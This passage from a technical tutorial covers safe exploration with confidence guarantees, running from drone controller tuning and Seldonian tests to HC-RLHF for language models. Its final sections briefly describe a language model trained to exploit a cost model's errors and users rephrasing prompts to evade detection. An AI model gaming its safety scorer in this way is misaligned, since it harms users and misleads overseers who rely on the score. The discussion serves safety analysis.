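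Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024) show in *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* that standard safe methods can fail in this way. Their algorithm, ETSO, compares each measurement with the model's prediction. If the two differ significantly, it switches to a safe backup controller and starts exploring afresh. They tested it on quadcopters in simulation and on hardware, and report that it stayed safe and performed better over time than existing methods.

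The backup controller must be safe both before and after the change. The trigger also can't react until there is a bad measurement, and the flight that produces it may already be unsafe. Small changes are the hardest to catch. Suppose wear lowers g by 0.15 at every gain, with s(a) = 0.05 and σ = 0.1. The difference between measurement and prediction then has a standard deviation of 0.11, so a trigger set at three standard deviations would fire because of the change on only about 5 per cent of flights. Until it fired, every policy whose true margin was below 0.15 before the wear would be unsafe. A more sensitive trigger would catch the change sooner but would also interrupt more healthy runs.

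*Heavy-tailed* noise produces large errors more often than the sub-Gaussian assumption allows, and a single one can exceed the safety margin. Suppose one flight in a hundred returns a constraint value that is too high by 1, perhaps because the gyroscope cut out. In 30 flights, the chance of at least one such reading is 26 per cent. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the margin after one flight is 0.57, which is too small to absorb the error. LoSBO is also vulnerable. With E = 0.1 and L = 2, the false reading would extend the certified range by up to 0.45 beyond what is justified, and LoSBO never withdraws a certificate.

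The bounds that Tokmak, Schön and Baumann derived by scenario programming allow for heavy tails. SAFE-BOCP also works with any noise on the constraint if the engineer can bound the probability of large errors. In both cases she has to know something about the rare errors, but she won't learn much about a one-in-a-hundred error from 30 flights.

Refitting the kernel settings during the run can break the guarantee, because a function with a finite norm at one length-scale may have an infinite norm at a longer one, and then no norm bound B is large enough. Data from early flights tend to make the fitted length-scale too long, which creates this risk.

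Fiedler and colleagues tested a length-scale four times too long, using the valid formula for β and δ = 0.01. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but each is around ten times δ. The return suffered more with a length-scale five times too short. Using the wrong family of kernel with the right length-scale made little difference to the return. LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on the kernel, so the engineer can refit the kernel as often as she likes.

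### Auditing a claimed δ

Before trusting a stated δ, the engineer can test the algorithm in simulation with the exact settings she plans to use on the drone. She starts with functions that barely satisfy her assumptions, with norms equal to B. For each function, she repeats the whole tuning run several times with new noise and counts the runs in which the true g was negative at any trial.

She should generate the functions in more than one way. Fiedler and colleagues used two methods, and the one based on special basis functions produced bumpier functions that seemed harder for the confidence bounds to contain, even though the norms were the same.

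If n independent runs are all clean, a failure rate of p or more is ruled out at 95 per cent confidence once

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

This gives the earlier figure of 59 runs for p = 5 per cent, and 299 for p = 1 per cent. If her plan allows one failure, the numbers rise to 93 and 473. She has to fix the plan in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would bias the test.

These numbers apply to one function. Testing 100 functions with 95 per cent confidence in all the conclusions together requires 757 clean runs for each function. An algorithm can also fail the audit when its true failure rate is below δ. If δ is 1 per cent and the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, 299 runs will all be clean only 22 per cent of the time.

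Testing each function separately is worth the effort when failures cluster on particular functions. With the norm bound of 2.5, an audit that drew a new function for every run would measure a failure rate of about 0.86 per cent and pass the algorithm. On the worst function, 13.38 per cent of runs fail, so the chance of 59 runs in a row without a failure is about 1 in 5,000.

Next, she should test the algorithm with its assumptions deliberately broken. She can double the true norm without changing the algorithm's bound B, make the algorithm's length-scale four times too long, add occasional outliers to the noise, or let the constraint drift during the run. No algorithm will pass all of these tests, so she needs to measure how quickly the failure rate climbs. A rough guess for B is acceptable if doubling the norm raises the failure rate from 0 to 1 per cent, but not if it raises it to 30 per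 cent.

She should also record how many runs never leave the starting policy, because an algorithm that never leaves it records no safety failures. The series of zeros for B = 20 included 68 per cent of runs that never left the starting policy.

A simulated audit tests the algorithm and its settings, but it can't show that the drone's constraint function resembles the simulated ones. To test that directly, she would have to do 299 full runs on the drone. At 30 five-second flights per run, that comes to 8,970 flights and 12.5 hours in the air, by which time the drone would have worn too much to count as the same machine.

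During the real run she can watch for signs that an assumption is wrong. Any of these is a reason to go back to the starting gains and check the settings:

- Too many readings fall far from their predictions. If the model is right and the noise is normal, about 1.4 of 30 readings should miss by more than two standard deviations, counting both s(a) and the noise. Five or more would happen only about 1 per cent of the time.
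- The confidence intervals for one policy, computed at different trials, have no value in common.
- Two readings imply a slope steeper than L. With E = 0.1, readings of 0.45 and 0.10 at gains 0.05 apart mean that g really changed by at least 0.15, a slope of at least 3.
- Even the smoothest function that fits the readings to within a hard noise limit has a norm above B.
- The starting gains give steadily worse readings when she flies them again every ten flights or so, which points to drift.
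- The fitted length-scale keeps growing while all the flights are still close together.
- A certified policy returns a constraint reading below zero. One such reading may be noise, but she should find out before she flies anything nearer the edge.

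## Policies with many parameters

SafeOpt and its successors tune between one and about twenty numbers. A neural-network policy has thousands of weights, and a language model has billions. The same search over that many weights would hardly move from its starting point, although the definition of a safe policy applies to any number of parameters.

A grid search is out of the question, since for a small network with 1,000 weights, even two values per weight give about 10³⁰¹ policies. Methods without a grid still need each trial to provide information about other policies, and the kernel makes that harder as the number of parameters grows. Suppose every parameter changes by a tenth of its length-scale. With the Matérn kernel from the quadrotor tests and κ = 1, one exact measurement of the old policy gives these predictions for the new one:

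| Number of parameters | Distance in length-scales | Correlation | s(a) at the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0000005 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 weights, a trial therefore gives almost no information about a policy whose weights all differ slightly from those tested. Longer length-scales would restore the correlation, but using them assumes that no single weight matters much. If that is false, the search may certify unsafe policies as safe. The distance between two policies' weights is also a poor measure of how differently they behave. Reordering the 32 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the policy unchanged, but the kernel treats each of the roughly 10³⁵ orderings as a different policy.

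The search also needs a safe starting policy. A drone controller can start with cautious, low gains, but a network with random weights has no equivalent setting. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) calls it impractical to ensure safety with such a network without further prior knowledge. It also notes that methods that explicitly maintain and expand a safe set work only for policies with few parameters.

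### Learning the system instead of scoring policies

SafeOpt reduces a whole flight to one score per quantity, and each score describes one policy. But the flight also contains hundreds of observations of what the drone did after a particular action in a particular state. Those observations can help predict the behaviour of any policy, however many weights it has.

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) applies this idea to problems with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithm, C-UCRL, is given the probability that each action leads to each state, but not the rewards or costs. The paper's example is a Mars rover that can predict its own movements but not which places are hazardous.

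For each state x and action u, the learner averages the costs it has observed and adds a margin:

$$\tilde c(x,u) = \hat c(x,u) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(SA(q+1)\pi^2t^3/3\delta\right)}{2N(x,u)}}$$

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, q is the number of constraints, t is the time at which the current episode began, and N is the number of times the learner has tried action u in state x. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the learner caps the cost estimate at 1, and it also uses 1 for any state-action pair it has never tried. It adds the same margin to the average reward, which makes it pessimistic about cost and optimistic about return.

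Because it knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the share of time y(x, u) that any policy will spend on each pair in the long run. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic return whose pessimistic average cost is within the budget C. If the margins hold, the true average cost c̄ satisfies

$$\sum_{x,u} \bar c(x,u)\,y(x,u) \le \sum_{x,u} \tilde c(x,u)\,y(x,u) \le C$$

The 1 − δ guarantee covers every policy the learner runs, at every time step, if the baseline policy it starts with is safe. The constraint limits long-run average cost, so the rover may still occasionally visit a hazardous place.

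With three states, two actions, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.29 after 1,000 steps spread evenly over the state-action pairs, and 0.035 after 100,000. C-UCRL returns to the baseline policy at the start of each episode to keep collecting data on every pair. Zheng and Ratliff prove that its regret grows like T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. (The inequality in the theorem's condition on δ is reversed, since the proof needs δ not to be too small, but this doesn't affect the safety result.) In a simulated choice between two options, always choosing the one with the higher reward would have violated the constraint, and the best policy chose it 75 per cent of the time. C-UCRL started at 50 per cent and approached 75 without exceeding it.

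### Continuous systems and unknown dynamics

A drone has infinitely many states, and the engineer may not know how it moves. ActSafe uses Gaussian processes to predict the next state from the current state and action. The norm bound B now limits the roughness of the dynamics, and the confidence bounds define a set 𝓜ₙ of plausible models. A policy with weights θ counts as safe if its expected total cost J_c stays within the budget under the worst of them:

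$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\theta, m) \le C$$

For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the return and picks safe policies that visit the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass the safety test. After these episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising the return.

As and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in every episode keeps its expected cost within the budget. They assume Gaussian noise, a cost function and dynamics with limited slopes, a correct B and at least one safe starting policy. They also give a number of episodes that is enough to find a policy that is nearly optimal among the reachable ones, but this number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

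In simulation, ActSafe with Gaussian processes explored two standard tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with only the average prediction did incur safety costs. ActSafe's caution lowered its final return.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. This version still broke the limits, but much less than other methods did. The theorem doesn't cover it, because nobody has shown that the disagreement is a valid confidence bound. It also needed a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which violations didn't count. A laboratory might be able to supervise such a warm-up, but an engineer with a single drone would have to get the data elsewhere.

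One possible source is a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old recordings. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a backup. Before each action, their algorithm SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, an action with an estimate of 12 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 16 isn't. (The actual rule gives later costs less weight.)

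SOOPER trains its main policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the backup policy would take over, and the main policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the backup would have earned. The main policy therefore benefits from avoiding the handover only if it can earn a higher return than the backup.

The guarantee again applies to expected cost and holds in every episode with probability 1 − δ. It requires a backup policy that is safe on the real system, and the theorem's penalty for model uncertainty is very large. With four state dimensions, noise of 0.1, β = 3, a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the penalty is about 8,900 times the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 8.9 to the cost of a step, so the backup policy would be in control almost all the time.

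Wendl and colleagues trained a small physical race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five runs, the reward roughly doubled and the measured cost stayed within its limit. These runs used neural networks, so they test the practical algorithm, not the theorem.

Finding the exact worst plausible model is usually too hard. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws M random models from the Gaussian process prior, clips them to the confidence bounds as data arrive, and requires a policy to be safe under all of them. If M is large enough, at least one sample is probably close to the real system. The safety guarantee holds for all episodes with probability 1 − 2δ, because the confidence bounds and the sampling can each fail with probability δ.

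The required number of samples, M, grows very quickly with the number of state dimensions. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives at least 162 samples for two dimensions and about 79 billion for the twelve dimensions of a quadrotor, without accounting for how close the nearest sample must be. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in their tests. On a race car, a version with neural networks improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit in three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with an obstacle.

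The guarantees for ActSafe, SOOPER and this sampling method limit only expected cost, so a single episode can still end in a collision. Wendl's and Vignola's teams both list limits that hold at individual states as future work. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the learner visits is safe. The proof follows the same steps as SafeOpt's, but the Lipschitz constant relates neighbouring states instead of neighbouring policies. It also requires the learner to move only between certified states, which a drone in a gust can't always do.

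### Putting a price on violations

Most deep reinforcement learning with constraints makes no claim about δ. *Lagrangian methods* subtract a penalty from the return and maximise

$$J_r(\theta) - \lambda\left(J_c(\theta) - C\right)$$

where J_r is the expected return. The multiplier λ isn't fixed in advance. After each update of the policy, the algorithm raises λ if the cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation.

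A price that starts at zero rises only when the policy breaks the limit. Suppose a single parameter a gives a return of 2a − a² and a cost of a, and the budget is 0.5. For a given price, the best choice is a = 1 − λ/2. If λ changes by the size of the excess each time, the learner tries

$$a = 1,\ 0.75,\ 0.625,\ 0.5625,\ \dots$$

The learner approaches the right answer, but every policy it tries on the way exceeds the limit. If λ changes three times as fast, the learner tries 1, 0.25, 0.625, 0.4375 and so on, alternating between exceeding the limit and being too cautious.

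Real training shows the same problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) trained policies with PPO, a common algorithm for neural networks, on two simulated driving tasks. It compared the standard price update with two alternatives from control engineering. The PID version also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing, and the ADRC version estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The constraint was violated this often during training:

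| Task | Standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |

The results varied widely between runs, and even the best average falls far short of the requirement that every trial be safe. Limits on individual states make training harder still, because each state needs its own Lagrange multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second network to supply these multipliers and reports that, with this network, the standard update makes training oscillate severely.

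*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) tries to keep each new policy close to the limit or below it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use data from the current policy to predict how a small change will affect return and cost. CPO picks the best change that is within the predicted budget and doesn't alter the policy's choices by more than a step size η. If the predictions for the current policy are exact, the next policy's cost is at most

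$$C + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average amount by which the new policy's choice of action raises or lowers the expected cost at any state. Achiam and colleagues write δ for the step size, but it isn't a probability, and the result has no confidence level. It doesn't allow for errors from estimating costs with a limited number of runs.

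With η = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the total discounted cost to exceed the budget by 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, that total can't exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the budget if the estimates were exact and the first policy were safe. They don't use it because its steps would be too small.

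Most people would still try these methods first, which is why Wendl and colleagues chose a Lagrangian-type method as one of their comparisons. Such a method adds only a few lines to a standard training program and needs no kernel, norm bound or safe starting policy. CPO has trained networks with thousands of parameters. If training happens in a simulator, violations do no damage, and the engineer needs a guarantee only for the policy she deploys.

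### Testing the finished policy

That guarantee is much easier to provide, because the engineer can train a policy any way she likes and then test it on data not used in training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces the approach to Thomas et al.'s 2015 work on high-confidence policy improvement. The approach later became the basis of *Seldonian algorithms*, which let the user state a constraint and the largest acceptable probability of breaking it.

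A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to propose a policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's safety. If the bound is zero or above, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the engineer keeps the existing controller.

Suppose the test part gives 1,000 independent safety scores between −1 and 1, where a policy is safe if its average score is non-negative. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution on that range, gives the lower bound

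$$\bar g - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With an average score ḡ of 0.1 and n = 1,000, the result depends on δ:

| δ | Margin | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.023 | Return the policy |
| 0.001 | 0.118 | −0.018 | No Solution Found |

With the same average, 1,382 scores would be enough for the policy to pass at δ = 0.001. Student's t-test, which uses the measured spread of the scores, can give a smaller margin. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the t-test's margin at δ = 0.001 is 0.049, and the policy passes with the original 1,000 scores. The t-test is exact only if the average is normally distributed, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores lie in a fixed range.

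The number of weights doesn't appear in either test. The candidate is a single policy, fixed before the engineer looks at the test data, so she doesn't need bounds that hold for all policies at once. But if she plans to train a new candidate after every failure and test it on fresh data, she has to divide δ among the attempts.

Here the 1 − δ guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, not policies that ran during training or the test. This gap is serious for a drone, because the simplest way to collect test scores is to fly the candidate before anyone has certified it. The engineer can instead reweight old flights according to how likely the candidate was to take the same actions. But over 350 decisions, a probability ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of about 3 × 10¹⁴, so a few flights may dominate the estimate.

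δ is also not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 teams test candidates at δ = 0.05, and 900 of the candidates are slightly unsafe. Up to about 45 of these will pass on average. If 80 of the 100 safe candidates pass too, 36 per cent of the released policies are unsafe, although the guarantee holds for every team. "No Solution Found" counts as a safe outcome, so all the rejected candidates help to keep the failure rate below δ. Taken to the extreme, an algorithm that always returns it satisfies the guarantee, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges. That paper's answer is to give this outcome a low score in the objective, so that a designer has a reason to find something better.

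### Language models

When the policy is a language model, a trial is one response to a prompt, and the return is a score for helpfulness. Testing before release suits a language model better than a drone, because the model can produce thousands of test responses without anyone acting on them.

The usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), begins with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. It trains a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons and uses a Lagrangian method to keep the average cost at or below zero, but it sets no confidence level for meeting that limit.

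*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, has the trained model answer them, and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above zero, the method returns no model.

To make a pass more likely, they train the model against a stricter limit than the test requires:

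$$\text{average cost} + K(\delta) \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau$$

Here τ is the chosen cost threshold, zero or below, and K depends on δ, the training batch and the number of test prompts. With δ = 0.1, batches of 64 responses and 4,000 test prompts, the recommended settings give K = 0.69. The test's margin would be 0.02 standard deviations, so the training margin is about 34 times what the test requires.

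Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B). They measured the failure rate on the smallest in 30 trials, each with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts. No returned model exceeded the cost limit on a large separate set of prompts.

Thirty trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is just enough to support δ = 0.1. But the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the result shows that the cautious training produced models within the limit, but the trials included no unsafe model for the test to reject.

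In a second experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts with thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. There was only one trial at each threshold. (As printed, the test compares the average cost with zero even when τ is lower, so for the stricter thresholds one has to subtract τ first.)

The extra caution didn't seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, with 15 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally harmless, a gap in harmlessness at least that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

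### When a learned model scores safety

The HC-RLHF theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method doesn't return a model whose average score from the cost model exceeds the threshold. How much this protects people depends on how well the cost model's scores measure harm.

An average can hide harmful responses. If 95 per cent of responses have a cost of −2 and the other 5 per cent are very harmful, with a cost of 10, the average is −1.4 and the model passes easily. The engineer could instead limit the share of harmful responses. If none of 4,000 test responses is harmful, the engineer can rule out a share above 0.075 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

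The zero on the cost scale is also a problem. HC-RLHF trains its cost model by minimising

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c^+ - c^-)}}$$

where c⁺ is the cost of the response that people judged more harmful and c⁻ is the cost of the other. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure, so the comparisons don't determine what an average cost of zero means. Safe RLHF has extra terms in its loss that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. Without them, someone has to check the threshold against human judgements before the test can show that a model is safe in any ordinary sense.

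A cost model can also be wrong about individual responses. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), an expert checked 94 responses that a Safe RLHF cost model had marked as safe and judged 8 of them unsafe. The sample is small and the paper was promoting its own cost model, but an error rate of 8.5 per cent is large when the aim is to keep harmful responses below 1 per cent. Testing on more prompts doesn't correct these errors, because it only reduces the statistical uncertainty in the cost model's average. Training can make the errors worse, since it rewards the language model for producing responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless.

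If the engineer can bound the error, she can tighten the constraint to allow for it. *Safety Game* (2025) considers a system that uses estimated risk scores to choose among candidate answers. If all the scores are within e of the true risks with probability at least 1 − δ, tightening the risk budget by 2e restores the guarantee with the same probability. The factor of 2 is needed because the method compares each answer with a reference answer, and both scores may be wrong. For the average cost in HC-RLHF, tightening the limit by e would be enough, but the total failure probability would be the test's δ plus the probability that e is too small.

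*Safety Game* suggests estimating e from repeated scoring, from paraphrases or from human judgements on separate examples. Repeated scoring can't reveal an error that the scorer makes every time. Human judgements can reveal such errors, but they have to cover responses from the newly trained model, because the cost model may be accurate on the old model's responses and wrong on the new model's.

Having people score the final test may be simpler. If they find 20 harmful responses among 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share below 5.9 per cent at δ = 0.05. The cost model can still guide training, where its mistakes make the trained model worse but don't invalidate the test. People may disagree or miss a subtle harm, so the certificate applies to the share of responses they would judge harmful.

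Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. They note that harmful prompts may become more common after release, and that users may rephrase prompts to avoid detection. For example, a released model might give harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts but to 30 per cent of prompts in some rare style. If that style grows from almost nothing to a tenth of the traffic, the share of harmful answers rises to about 3 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed since it passed the test.
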